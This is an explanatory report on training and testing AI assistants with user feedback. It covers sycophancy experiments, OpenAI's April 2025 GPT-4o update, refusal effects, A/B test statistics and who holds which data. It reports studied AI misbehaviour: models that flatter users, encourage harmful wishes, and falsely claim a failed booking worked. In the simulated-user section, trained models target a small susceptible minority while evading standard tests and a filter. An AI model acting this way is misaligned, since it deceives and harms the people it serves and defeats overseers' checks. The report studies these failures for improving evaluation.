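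When a user kept arguing for a wrong answer in one test, the accurate version still ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the version without instructions and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one. Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. Participants rated their satisfaction at 3.76 out of 5 with the accurate version and 4.41 with the version without instructions. They also found the accurate version less respectful and less trustworthy.

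The policy questions had no correct answers, so these participants were not choosing falsehood over truth. The instructions changed both the assistant's tone and its willingness to agree, so participants may have disliked being contradicted, or only the way the assistant did it. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for users' well-being, warns that when ratings reward affirmation, models learn to confuse emotional support with endorsing what the user believes. If users mainly want the support, a developer could train an assistant to be frank and still popular.

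The two sycophantic versions did not get significantly better ratings than the version without instructions, but that version already sided with users' stated opinions between 72% and 80% of the time. A neutral assistant would do so about half the time.

Another 198 people revised emails using feedback from one of the versions. An AI grader did not rate the final emails significantly better or worse when the feedback came from the more popular versions. But the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Emails improved by an average of 0.30 points on a five-point scale, and the confidence interval includes an advantage of up to 0.18 points for emails revised with the accurate version over those revised with the uninstructed one.

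There is more evidence on how users react to refusals. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) uses the randomness in language models' answers to estimate the effect of a refusal. In the conversation logs WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, the same model sometimes refused a request and sometimes answered a nearly identical one, so Kireyev compared what users did next. The effect could be measured precisely for 13 combinations of model and log. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect, though in one Kireyev suspects that persistent users were retrying the request.

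Kireyev also cites a study by Pasch of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, in which refusing on ethical grounds cut a model's win rate from 36% to 8%. Neither analysis separates justified refusals from excessive ones, so users were probably right to dislike some of them. But a developer who trained a model to win votes or prolong conversations would discourage both kinds. The result can be as extreme as Peng and colleagues' uncorrected reward model, which favoured answering almost any request.

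Some harms from answers that users like appear only over many conversations. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people who repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic AI became less satisfied with their real-life social interactions during the study. Yet given a choice, most participants picked the sycophantic AI over more balanced ones because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because they thought its advice was better. Votes on individual answers would have reflected that ease but not the decline in satisfaction with their social interactions.

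### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a product becoming too agreeable is an update to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI offered to ChatGPT's some 500 million weekly users. OpenAI described the update in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

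OpenAI develops such updates by testing many small changes to the training process separately and then combining them in one model. This update combined changes involving user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and fresher data, among others. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to the existing rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety.

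The combined model did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which run without live users. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch. Some were concerned about a change in tone and style, and some thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good test results and chose to launch.

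The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. As with Cursor's test of Composer, some of these reactions had also served as a reward in training, so the test could not be an independent check when OpenAI decided whether to release the model. The testers' impressions were the only evidence that depended on neither users' approval nor the existing offline tests.

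Press accounts describe a clearer warning. The New York Times investigated the episode in an article syndicated by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. According to four employees, OpenAI had narrowed many candidate updates to a handful, and users preferred one known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises the investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. OpenAI maintains that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, in which case its main failure was one of measurement. But if the press accounts are right, staff had identified the problem and the company went ahead because the numbers were good, so a better test might not have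 prevented the release.

OpenAI promised several changes:

- to add tests for sycophancy to the release process
- to treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results are good
- to give more weight to testers' impressions, and to let some users try updates early and comment on them
- to announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations
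- to revise how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily
- to let users choose between several default personalities

### How much of it the votes caused

In its first post, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second, it gives a more cautious "early assessment" that each change, though beneficial when tested alone, may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It also saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened generally.

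On this account, the votes may have rewarded flattery directly, or the new rewards may have diluted the one that discouraged it. Dilution can be enough to make flattering answers win, even if the new rewards score flattering and frank answers equally. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, while an older reward scores the flattering answer 0.3 points higher. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the frank answer wins, because its weighted advantage is 0.14 and the flattering answer's is 0.09. If the developer cuts the main reward's weight to 0.4 to make room for the new rewards, the frank answer's advantage falls to 0.08 and the flattering answer wins.

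OpenAI could have separated these explanations by training versions of the update that each left out one change and measuring how sycophantic each version was. It reports no such experiment in either post. The company established that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic and that its release process failed to stop it, but how much the votes contributed is still unknown.

Models can also become sycophantic without any votes. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models at every stage of training. After fine-tuning on example answers, but before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high on three sycophancy tests as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

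So a developer who ignored votes could still end up with a sycophantic assistant. But these results don't rule out votes as a cause in the GPT-4o case. The three models learned from comparisons between answers, not from a live product's votes, and GPT-4o had been through all these stages long before the update. People's preferences may also affect fine-tuning indirectly. OpenAI says some of its example answers come from existing models, which may already have learned to please people.

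### Training on simulated users

An experiment can isolate the effect of votes by training a model on them alone. Williams, Carroll and colleagues did this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), with simulated users because using real ones would have been costly and possibly unethical. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round of conversations, the team used KTO to train the model on the answers with especially good or bad ratings, then ran another round with the updated model.

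The team built four scenarios in which a harmful answer could earn a good rating.

| Scenario | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | An answer that doesn't mention the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
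| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | Advice that leads to a pleasant experience, which the simulation provides if the user goes ahead | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, despite the model's safety training, and became more extreme as training went on. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

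In these first runs, the model could win over every user this way. The team then made the therapy scenario more realistic by dividing users into a susceptible group, who rewarded encouragement, and the rest, who rewarded sound advice. The background text about each user included hints about their group, for example by implying that the person was gullible or independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the background text distinguished the groups in some other way than by implying gullibility.

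A simple example shows why the majority did not protect the minority. Suppose encouragement earns one point more than sound advice from susceptible users and one point less from everyone else. If 2% of users are susceptible, encouraging everyone changes the average reward by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, while encouraging only the susceptible users changes it by +0.02. A model will therefore learn to give everyone sound advice unless it can tell the groups apart, in which case it will learn to encourage only the susceptible users. If fewer users are susceptible, the gain is smaller but the best strategy is the same.

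Standard tests did not detect the problem because their questions lacked the hints that triggered the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran two published sycophancy tests and one toxicity test on the trained models, and the scores often barely changed. In the therapy scenario where 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ from those of the original model.

Two kinds of safeguard had mixed results. First, the team added ordinary safety data to the training. Even when that made up 75% of the data, it reduced the harm only slightly, but the model did better on the published tests. A developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

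The second safeguard was a filter, GPT-4o-mini, which read each conversation and removed those it judged harmful before the model trained on them. The team tried four versions, including one with a written set of principles and one that kept the harmful conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best. In the therapy and political scenarios, the filter removed most of the harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking scenario, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead discouraged users from travelling, for instance by mentioning bad weather. The filter was worse at recognising this, and a real traveller might not notice it either.

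These experiments show what training can do when some users reward harmful answers and the model can recognise those users. They cannot show how many real people would reward such answers, because the team wrote the susceptible users' tastes into the simulation. Williams and colleagues describe the smoking scenario as unrealistic. The simulated users also rate every answer consistently, whereas only a few per cent of real messages get a vote, and real voters disagree. With such sparse and noisy ratings, a model might take far longer to learn to target 2% of users, or might never learn to.

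The simulation also leaves out things that might restrain a model in a real product. A company normally combines votes with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and a customer who doesn't get a ticket will complain. But some real users have told their assistant far more about themselves than the short descriptions in this experiment reveal, which would make them easier to recognise.

### Votes on real conversations with Claude

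Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and two other institutions looked for similar patterns among real users. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They wanted to find conversations that could weaken a person's own judgement, and distinguished three kinds:

- In reality distortion, the assistant supports a false belief, for example by confirming that the user's colleagues are spying on them.
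- In value judgement distortion, the user lets the assistant decide what is right or wrong, such as whether a partner is "toxic".
- In action distortion, the user hands over a personal decision or act, for instance by sending a breakup message that the assistant wrote.

A small Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. The ratings measure the potential for distortion, because a conversation rarely shows what happened to the user afterwards. In its own summary, Anthropic reports severe potential in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Milder cases were much more common, and the risk was concentrated in conversations about relationships, health and society.

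The evidence on votes comes from a separate sample of 563,612 conversations that users rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these ratings, 79.8% were thumbs-up. The share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion. Sharma and colleagues chart the rates for each kind but don't give the numbers.

The researchers also looked for conversations in which the distortion seemed to have happened, such as those where users wrote that they had sent the assistant's message. For value judgements and actions, the pattern reversed, and the share of thumbs-up was well below 79.8%. For reality distortion, however, users who had apparently adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up than average.

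The way the researchers identified these cases weakens the evidence that people like such answers at first and regret them once they have acted. A conversation often qualified because the user expressed regret, with phrases such as "I should have listened to my own intuition", and people who write that tend to vote thumbs-down. Someone who sent the message and was glad of it had less reason to come back and say so. For reality distortion, the signs included phrases such as "you've opened my eyes", which themselves express approval. The results show that some users came to regret answers and that others stayed happy with false ones, but not how common either outcome is.

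Timing may also explain part of the higher approval. The share of thumbs-up in the sample rose from about 73% in December 2024 to about 84% in October 2025, and conversations with potential for distortion became more common over the same period. More of them therefore come from months when approval was higher overall. The published comparison doesn't correct for this, because it uses a single baseline for the whole period. However, even if all of these conversations came from the months with the highest approval, their average would rise by only about four points.

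Sharma and colleagues report that the pattern was consistent across subjects, so it doesn't come only from a preference for certain topics. They acknowledge that users rated whole conversations and that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. These users usually asked for a verdict or a script, and people tend to be pleased when they get what they asked for.

The team also tested whether a reward model would reproduce the users' preference. It wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited a distorting answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each. It then used a standard Anthropic reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best. The share of distorting answers among those picked changed little as the number of answers to choose from grew. So this reward model did not show the strong preference for distorting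 answers that the votes might suggest, but it did not discourage them either.

Some of these examples also raise doubts about what counts as distortion. In one, a user who is overwhelmed by work and hasn't eaten by early afternoon asks the assistant to "just decide for me". The reward model preferred an answer that told the user to eat and then work for 45 minutes. The lower-scoring answer gave much the same advice but left the decision to the user. The researchers count the first answer as distorting, yet many people in that position would later be grateful for it. The researchers accept that their results may partly reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others.

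### Would the proposed remedies work?

A developer could ask for ratings later, when users know how things turned out. This should help with failures that become obvious, such as a booking that turns out not to exist or an AI-written message that gets a bad response. It would help less with false beliefs, since most of the users who Sharma and colleagues found had adopted such beliefs kept them. Their study didn't test delayed ratings, because users expressed the regret it found in the same conversation as the advice. Training on later ratings could also reward a model for influencing what users go on to believe. Williams and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that manipulation gets worse when training takes account of rewards further in the future. They tried training over as many as ten turns, but the training was too unstable to test the idea.

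The value of OpenAI's promise to give long-term satisfaction more weight depends on how the company measures it. If satisfaction means that users come back, the GPT-4o episode is evidence against the remedy, because users were reportedly more likely to return to HH every day. The participants who preferred a sycophantic AI for their personal dilemmas might well have kept using it. A better measure would ask a random sample of users, weeks later, whether particular advice had worked out, and check their answers against facts where possible. This is slow and expensive, so it suits occasional checks on a model better than training, which needs huge numbers of ratings. Letting users choose a personality doesn't solve the problem, since most of the participants chose the sycophantic AI.

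A cap on the weight of votes limits how much of the main reward a model can give up to please users. Suppose a combined reward gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and the predicted chance of a thumbs-up a weight of 0.1. The chance can differ by at most 1 between two answers, so votes can make up for at most 0.1 / 0.7, or about 0.14, points of helpfulness. By the formula for reward models, annotators would prefer the more helpful of two answers that far apart only about 54% of the time. A cap would also have limited the dilution that OpenAI suspects, if the company had kept the weight of its main reward high.

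But the cap offers no protection when the main reward scores the two answers equally, because even votes with little weight then decide between them. Anthropic's reward model scored distorted answers almost the same as undistorted ones, so a small weight on votes could be enough to favour the distorted ones. Reducing the weight also doesn't necessarily reduce harm in proportion, as the farewells in Meta's experiment with hearts showed. A cap therefore works best together with a main reward that penalises sycophancy. It also has to cover the decision to release a model, where OpenAI relied on users' approval a second time.

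Separate tests for sycophancy would probably have caught the GPT-4o update, because the change affected ordinary conversations and was clear within days. But one overall score is not enough. A test that counted only validation would not have distinguished Naveed and Fain's two sycophantic versions, which both validated users in 94% of answers. The strongly sycophantic version took both sides of the same moral conflict in 63% of cases, compared with 41% for the mild one.

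Tests are least reliable when a model behaves badly only towards certain users. To find such behaviour, a developer could add the background information that vulnerable users provide to its test questions, and compare the answers with those given to other users. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting the model's answers in the kinds of conversations it was trained on. Usually only the company that trained the model can do this, and an AI judge that reads the conversations will still miss subtle cases, such as the assistant that talked people out of their trips.

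OpenAI's decision to let testers' impressions block a launch is the remedy that most directly addresses what went wrong in April 2025. Testers noticed something that none of the metrics had shown, without having to know in advance what to measure. But they would be unlikely to encounter a behaviour that only 2% of users see. The case for trusting them also rests on one episode in which they were right, and OpenAI gave no figures for how often testers had raised similar doubts about updates that proved harmless.

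## Using feedback to compare models before and after release

Developers can also use reactions to compare models without training on those reactions. For example, they can give half of an assistant's users a new version and see whether it gets more hearts than the old one. This is safer than training, because a model that is never trained on hearts can't learn to write goodbyes to get them. But a developer who tries 20 versions and releases the one with the most hearts is still selecting for hearts, though much more weakly than a training algorithm that compares millions of answers.

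### How many answers an A/B test needs

An A/B test assigns users to versions at random, so the groups should differ only by chance, apart from the version they get. Both versions also run on the same days. A comparison of this month's votes with last month's lacks both the random assignment and the shared dates. In the ratings of Claude that Sharma and colleagues studied, the share of thumbs-up rose by about 11 percentage points in ten months. Either better models or a change in who was voting could explain the increase.

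Chance differences between the groups can still be large when reactions are rare. To compare a reaction rate p₁ for the old version with p₂ for the new one, each version needs about this many answers:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the test to a 5% risk of reporting a difference where none exists. The 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, known as 80% power. Meta's assistant gets hearts on about 0.1% of its messages. To detect a rise of a tenth, to 0.11%, the test needs 7.84 × 0.0021 / 0.0001², or about 1.6 million answers per version. A test that counts negative follow-up messages, which Peng and colleagues put at about 17% in WildChat, needs far fewer answers.

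| Reaction | Old rate | New rate | Answers needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 0.1% | 0.11% | 1.6 million |
| Heart | 0.1% | 0.101% | 158 million |
| Negative follow-up | 17% | 18.7% | 8,000 |
| Negative follow-up | 17% | 17.17% | 770,000 |

Detecting a change a tenth as large takes roughly a hundred times as many answers. Cursor's 3.13% fall in dissatisfied follow-ups is small, but if the old rate was also around 17%, about 77,000 answers per version would be enough to detect it.

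The figures for follow-ups are optimistic because the classifier that finds complaints makes mistakes. If it catches 70% of complaints and wrongly flags 5% of other messages, a real rise from 17% to 18.7% would be measured as a rise from 16.1% to 17.2%. The test would then need about 18,000 answers per version instead of 8,000, which is still a tiny fraction of the number needed with hearts.

Another way to detect smaller changes is to reduce the noise. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) describes how Pinterest did this when measuring the relevance of its search results. Human labels were so expensive that Pinterest had to use small samples, and its tests could reliably detect only changes of at least about 1.3% to 1.5%. Pinterest switched to labels from a language model, which allowed larger samples. It also began sampling separately from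 different groups of queries, so that differences between the groups no longer added noise. The grouping accounted for most of the improvement. An assistant's developer could group conversations in the same way, since hearts are much more common in emotional chats than elsewhere.

Smaller products can detect only large differences. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) reports A/B tests of a software agent, each lasting two to three weeks and collecting at least 150 user ratings per condition, on a scale from 1 to 5. If such ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, a test of that size can reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 points. Changing the underlying language model affected ratings more than changing the software around it. The researchers also trained a model to predict users' ratings, and adding its predictions made more of the results statistically significant.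 The extra precision is useful only if users who don't rate their sessions resemble those who do, which is doubtful.

### What Meta's million prompts could show

Han and colleagues gave each version of Meta's assistant at least a million prompts, fewer than the 1.6 million in the table. A real 10% rise in hearts therefore had just under a 60% chance of reaching statistical significance. An observed rise of less than about 9% could not have been significant, so a significant result was likely to overstate the true rise. If the true rise were 5%, the result would be significant only about one time in five, and the observed rise would then be at least 9%.

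The moderate version's 9.7% rise had a p-value of 0.034. If the two versions were really equal, a difference at least this large would appear by chance 3.4% of the time. But the calculation treats prompts as independent, although some users give hearts much more freely than others. If each user sends m prompts, and ρ is the correlation between the reactions of one user to different answers, the variance is larger than the calculation assumes by a factor of

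1 + (m − 1)ρ

If the million prompts came from 100,000 users with ten prompts each, a correlation of only 0.02 would raise the p-value from 0.034 to just over 0.05, the usual cut-off, and a correlation of 0.05 would raise it to about 0.08. In practice a few heavy users send a large share of the prompts, which makes the problem worse. The team also compared two versions with the baseline. The simplest correction for two comparisons lowers the cut-off to 0.025, which the 9.7% rise fails to meet even without any correlation. The aggressive version's 28% rise would remain significant unless the variance were about nine times what the team assumed.

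The usual remedy is to calculate one figure per user and compare users instead of prompts. GitHub does this for most of its measures, according to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), which describes tests of a single model meant to replace three. The software-agent study instead assigned each new conversation to a version at random, so the same person could try several. This helps cancel out differences between strict and generous raters, but if someone who has used several versions comes back the next day, nobody can tell which one led them to return.

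GitHub doesn't adjust its p-values for the number of measures or candidate models. If a company tracks 20 unrelated measures and nothing has changed, at least one will look significant 64% of the time. GitHub guards against such false positives by reading each result alongside the full set of measures and its staff's own testing of the model.

The GitHub paper also warns that a non-significant difference does not show that two versions are equally good. This matters most for rare reactions. A test with 8,000 answers per version is big enough to detect a 10% rise in complaints, but at Meta's rate the old version would receive only about eight hearts. If the new version received half as many, the test would almost never detect the drop. A developer who wants to rule out harm has to decide in advance how large a drop would be acceptable, then check that the confidence interval excludes any larger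 drop.

### Predicting the result before users see the model

Live tests are slow, and they expose users to versions that may be worse. Han and colleagues therefore also used their heart classifier to predict the tests' results. They had ten earlier versions of the assistant answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the classifier's scores for each version. The correlation between these averages and the changes in how often users gave hearts, as measured in A/B tests, was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the lower end is a strong correlation. The team concluded that Meta could use the score, together with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, to block releases that users would like less.

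None of the ten versions had trained on hearts, though, and a classifier that makes good predictions for such versions can still be wrong about versions trained to score highly on it. Its score for any answer combines the answer's real appeal with some error. If a version hasn't trained on the score, many of these errors cancel out over 10,000 prompts. But a version that trains on the score learns from answers picked for their high scores, and some of those scores were high only because the classifier was wrong.

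Suppose the real appeal of answers and the error in the classifier's scores vary equally, each with a standard deviation of 1. If a model writes four answers and training keeps the one with the highest score, that answer scores about 1.46 points above average. Only half of this gain is real appeal, and the rest is error, even though the classifier may be as accurate as before on ordinary answers.

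The only direct evidence of how well the classifier predicts hearts for heart-trained versions comes from the two in Meta's A/B test. The classifier's average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, while hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. It correctly predicted that both versions would get more hearts and that the aggressive one would gain more. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the classifier was trained on data with extra hearts, and two versions are too few to show how reliable its predictions are.

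A larger test at Meta shows how badly such a classifier can fail. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained one to predict whether a user would start a new session within six hours. Each candidate version answered 4,832 prompts from past conversations, and the team compared its average score from the classifier with that of the version it might replace. They then used the results of earlier A/B tests to fit a formula that combined the score with a few other facts about the candidate, including whether it was in a higher or lower capability tier than that version. Without changing the formula, they used it to make predictions for 113 comparisons in eight later A/B tests.

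| | Classifier's score alone | Full formula |
|---|---|---|
| Clear predictions of a rise or fall in engagement | 72 | 75 |
| The live test agreed | 24 | 58 |
| The live test found the opposite | 31 | 0 |
| The live test found no significant change | 17 | 17 |

All 31 reversed predictions compared models from different tiers. In an earlier batch of tests, the classifier got all 22 such comparisons backwards, and the researchers attributed the formula's success there to the tier information. The formula mostly corrected the classifier's errors in judging models of a different capability.

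When both models came from the same tier, the formula helped little. It was right in 25 of its 42 clear predictions, compared with 23 of 40 for the classifier alone. As Li, Nath and colleagues acknowledge, Meta uses the tool mainly to choose between stages of one model's training and between system prompts, where the two candidates usually share a tier. The tool can still help decide which candidates to test live, because neither method predicted the wrong direction in any of the 78 same-tier comparisons.

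The choice of prompts also matters. The team had a language model find the points in old conversations where a better answer would have made the most difference. A set of 100 such prompts scored 66% on a measure that combines the share of predictions that were right with the share of real changes that were predicted, compared with 32% for 100 random prompts. The advantage shrank to 3 points with 1,000 prompts. A developer presumably learns little about which model is better from greetings and trivial requests, so they mostly dilute a small test.

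Each of these A/B tests took a week. The team found that results significant at both three and seven days never changed direction, so shorter tests may often be enough to tell which version users come back to more. Neither period is long enough to measure effects that take months. Li, Nath and colleagues also warn that a user may return within six hours because the answer was useful or because it was not, and they recommend against using the predictions to approve a launch.

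### Turning complaints into tests

Unlike a fall in hearts, complaints can show a developer what to fix once somebody has worked out what they have in common. Dianne Penn, who heads product for Anthropic's research teams, gives an example from 2023 in Lenny's Podcast's *Anthropic’s first technical PM on token maxing, the jagged edge* (2026). Users kept telling her that Claude 2 was bad at following instructions. She asked them for their exact requests and Claude's answers, and found that about 80% of them meant that Claude couldn't write valid JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. A single missing bracket can make a whole answer unreadable to a program.

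Penn's team turned 30 to 40 of these failures into test cases, each with a prompt and a correct answer, and Anthropic has run the test on new versions of Claude since then. Penn says the new versions now pass 99.9% or 100% of the time. The original cases, run once each, could not have supported a figure that precise, because a model that passes 40 different cases could still fail about 7% of similar requests. Anthropic must have added cases or run each one many times. But a few dozen examples were enough for researchers to establish that the fault was real and see what to work on.

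The same method can split a complaint into several faults. When users report that Claude "hallucinated", Penn's team reads the conversations that users have agreed to share. Claude may have answered from memory when it should have searched, or found the right document and taken the wrong facts from it. Each fault needs a different fix and its own test. Penn adds that a good test should also include cases where the model already behaves correctly, because otherwise a fix can go too far without anyone noticing. No team can read all the feedback from millions of users. *拆解Anthropic*, an article from the Chinese financial news outlet 华尔街见闻, reports that Anthropic has Claude group the feedback into recurring themes before people judge which ones matter.

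Developers also build tests from ordinary use. Anthropic's *Evals for Taste* (2026), the summary of a talk about an agent that makes slides, describes a test that replays real users' projects whenever the model changes. The test measures quality, cost, delay and errors in under six hours. Signs of user dissatisfaction now also help guide the agent's development.

Cursor's test suite, CursorBench, is the best documented of these. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Cursor built it after noticing that scores on public benchmarks no longer matched how developers received the models. One task consists of an error report and the single word "fix". Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* describes the company's tool for tracing saved code back to the request that produced it. The tool gives Cursor real requests from its own engineers, each paired with a solution that the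 engineer kept.

Jain gives three reasons why public benchmarks fall short:

- Many of them consist of bug fixes or puzzles, which are only part of what developers ask agents to do.
- They tend to accept a narrow set of solutions, or add requirements to the task until only a few solutions are valid, whereas real requests are short and allow many good answers.
- Their tasks come from public code that models have often seen in training. OpenAI stopped reporting one well-known benchmark after finding that leading models could reproduce its solutions from memory.

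Cursor replaces the tasks in its suite every few months. The tasks roughly doubled in size between the first and third versions as developers gave agents bigger jobs, a change that a fixed benchmark would have missed. On the current version, 4.1, Cursor lists Gemini 4 Neon first with 65.4%, so the suite can still separate the strongest models.

CursorBench, however, probably contains too few of the requests that agents handle worst, because when an engineer discards everything an agent wrote, the tool has no saved code to trace. Tests built from complaints have the opposite bias because they start from failures, so a developer who uses both will miss less. Cursor's engineers may also make different requests than its customers do, and the code they keep is not always good.

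For these reasons Cursor also experiments on live users. These experiments catch changes that score well with a grader but make the agent worse to work with. They can also show which parts of the product matter. When Cursor removed the agent's tool for searching code by meaning, results worsened most for questions about large projects. Jain reports that CursorBench rankings match live test results better than public benchmark rankings do.

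### When the training signal is also the test

Meta used its heart classifier both to check new models and as a reward in training. Once a model has been trained on the classifier, a high score mostly confirms that the training worked. An A/B test that counts real hearts is a more independent check, because it can reveal answers that scored well on the classifier but that users didn't like. But only a measure that doesn't depend on hearts, such as the helpfulness score, can show whether answers that earn more hearts are more useful.

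The same goes for the A/B tests of Composer and the GPT-4o update. Good results in those tests could rule out some technical failures, such as a classifier that had misclassified entries in the log, but could not show that the user reactions were worth optimizing for.

Nie and colleagues tried to keep training and testing somewhat independent by using different reward models. Their main reward model, which guides the reinforcement learning, scores one answer at a time. For evaluation, they add another that compares two answers and picks the better one. An answer that scores well because of a quirk in the first model may not do well on the second. But the team built both from the same version of Llama and trained them on annotators' preferences, so they probably share many mistakes, including any that the annotators made. Seven of the eight versions that the team released to the public raised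 engagement in week-long A/B tests, by as much as 19.4% on one measure. The offline checks were usually right about engagement, the team's stated goal, but the A/B tests were not designed to show whether people were better off.

A test made from complaints can lose its value in a similar way. Anthropic wrote the JSON test so that researchers could improve Claude on it. A near-perfect score is good evidence that this fault has gone, but poor evidence that Claude now follows instructions well in general, which was the original complaint. A developer can keep some of the failed conversations out of training and test on them, but if they all concern JSON, the test will still measure only JSON, so new complaints are a better guide to what remains wrong.

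Bug counts and user surveys taken later are more useful as independent checks, because a model can't improve them merely by pleasing users sooner or more often. They could show whether the faster measures still correlate with better results. They stay independent only if the company keeps them out of the reward, and the company will be more tempted to add them the better they predict what users need.

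## Which companies can collect the signal and which can train on it

A company can use reactions for both training and live tests only if it has a product in which people react and a model it can change. Many organisations have only one of these, and some have neither.

| | Runs a product | Does not run a product |
|---|---|---|
| Trains models | OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (Meta AI) | University groups, such as the ETH Zurich researchers who worked on hindsight self-distillation |
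| Does not train models | Cursor when it started; compar:IA, the French Ministry of Culture's comparison site | METR, a research group that tests models for dangerous abilities; the UK AI Security Institute |

The four companies that do both are integrated developers. METR and the UK institute are evaluation-only actors, which test models but don't train them or serve them to the public.

Some companies don't fit neatly into one category. Meta has published the weights (the trained parameters) of its Llama models, so other companies can host Llama in their own products. When a user of such a product gives an answer a thumbs-down, the host records the vote, and Meta doesn't see it unless the host shares it. The host can fine-tune its copy of Llama on those votes and release the result to the same users. It is then a small-scale integrated developer, although it lacks Meta's records of the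 original training.

A company that rents the models in its product has less freedom. Cursor's entry in Slack's app directory lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google as well as Cursor's own. If a programmer asks one of OpenAI's models for a function through Cursor and then deletes half of it, OpenAI's servers have processed the request and the code, but only Cursor's editor can record the deletion. OpenAI might receive a complaint, because an editor normally sends the earlier conversation along with the next request. But the Slack entry gives the retention setting as "ZDR", or zero data retention, which means that a supplier doesn't keep what it processes. OpenAI, the only one of the two companies that can change the model's weights, is then left without the reactions that Cursor has.

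Cursor can still learn a lot from such a log. It can randomly assign programmers to models from different suppliers, see which model's code lasts longest, and send each kind of request to the model that handles it best. OpenAI can't run this experiment by itself because it doesn't control which model each Cursor user gets. So a company with no model of its own can use feedback to choose better among suppliers' models, but it depends on the suppliers to fix the faults it finds.

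A company may also have both a product and a model but not be allowed to train the model on data from the product. GitHub doesn't train on data from the business plans of Copilot, its coding assistant. If those customers' contracts permit it, GitHub can count how often their programmers accept a suggestion, but it can't use those acceptances as a training reward.

### What each side holds

The two kinds of company hold different records.

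| Record | Who normally has it | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' comparisons | The company that trains | Judging several answers to one prompt by a common standard |
| Rollouts, the model's complete attempts at training tasks | The company that trains | Seeing which behaviour earned a high reward |
| Intermediate checkpoints, saved copies of the model from different stages of training | The company that trains | Finding out when a habit appeared |
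| Token probabilities | Whoever runs the weights | Correcting for differences between the model that answered and the one in training |
| Weights | The company that trains, unless it publishes them | Changing the model |
| Real tasks | The company that serves | Finding requests that nobody thought to test |
| Reactions | The company that serves | Learning what users thought of an answer |
| Random assignment | The company that serves | Telling the effect of a model from differences between its users |
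| Later behaviour | The company that serves | Checking whether code lasted or a user came back |

A few developers publish more than a model's final weights. Kleine Buening and colleagues, for example, could start from two checkpoints of Olmo3, one saved after fine-tuning and one after preference training. But outsiders rarely get the rollouts or annotators' comparisons used to train a leading commercial model.

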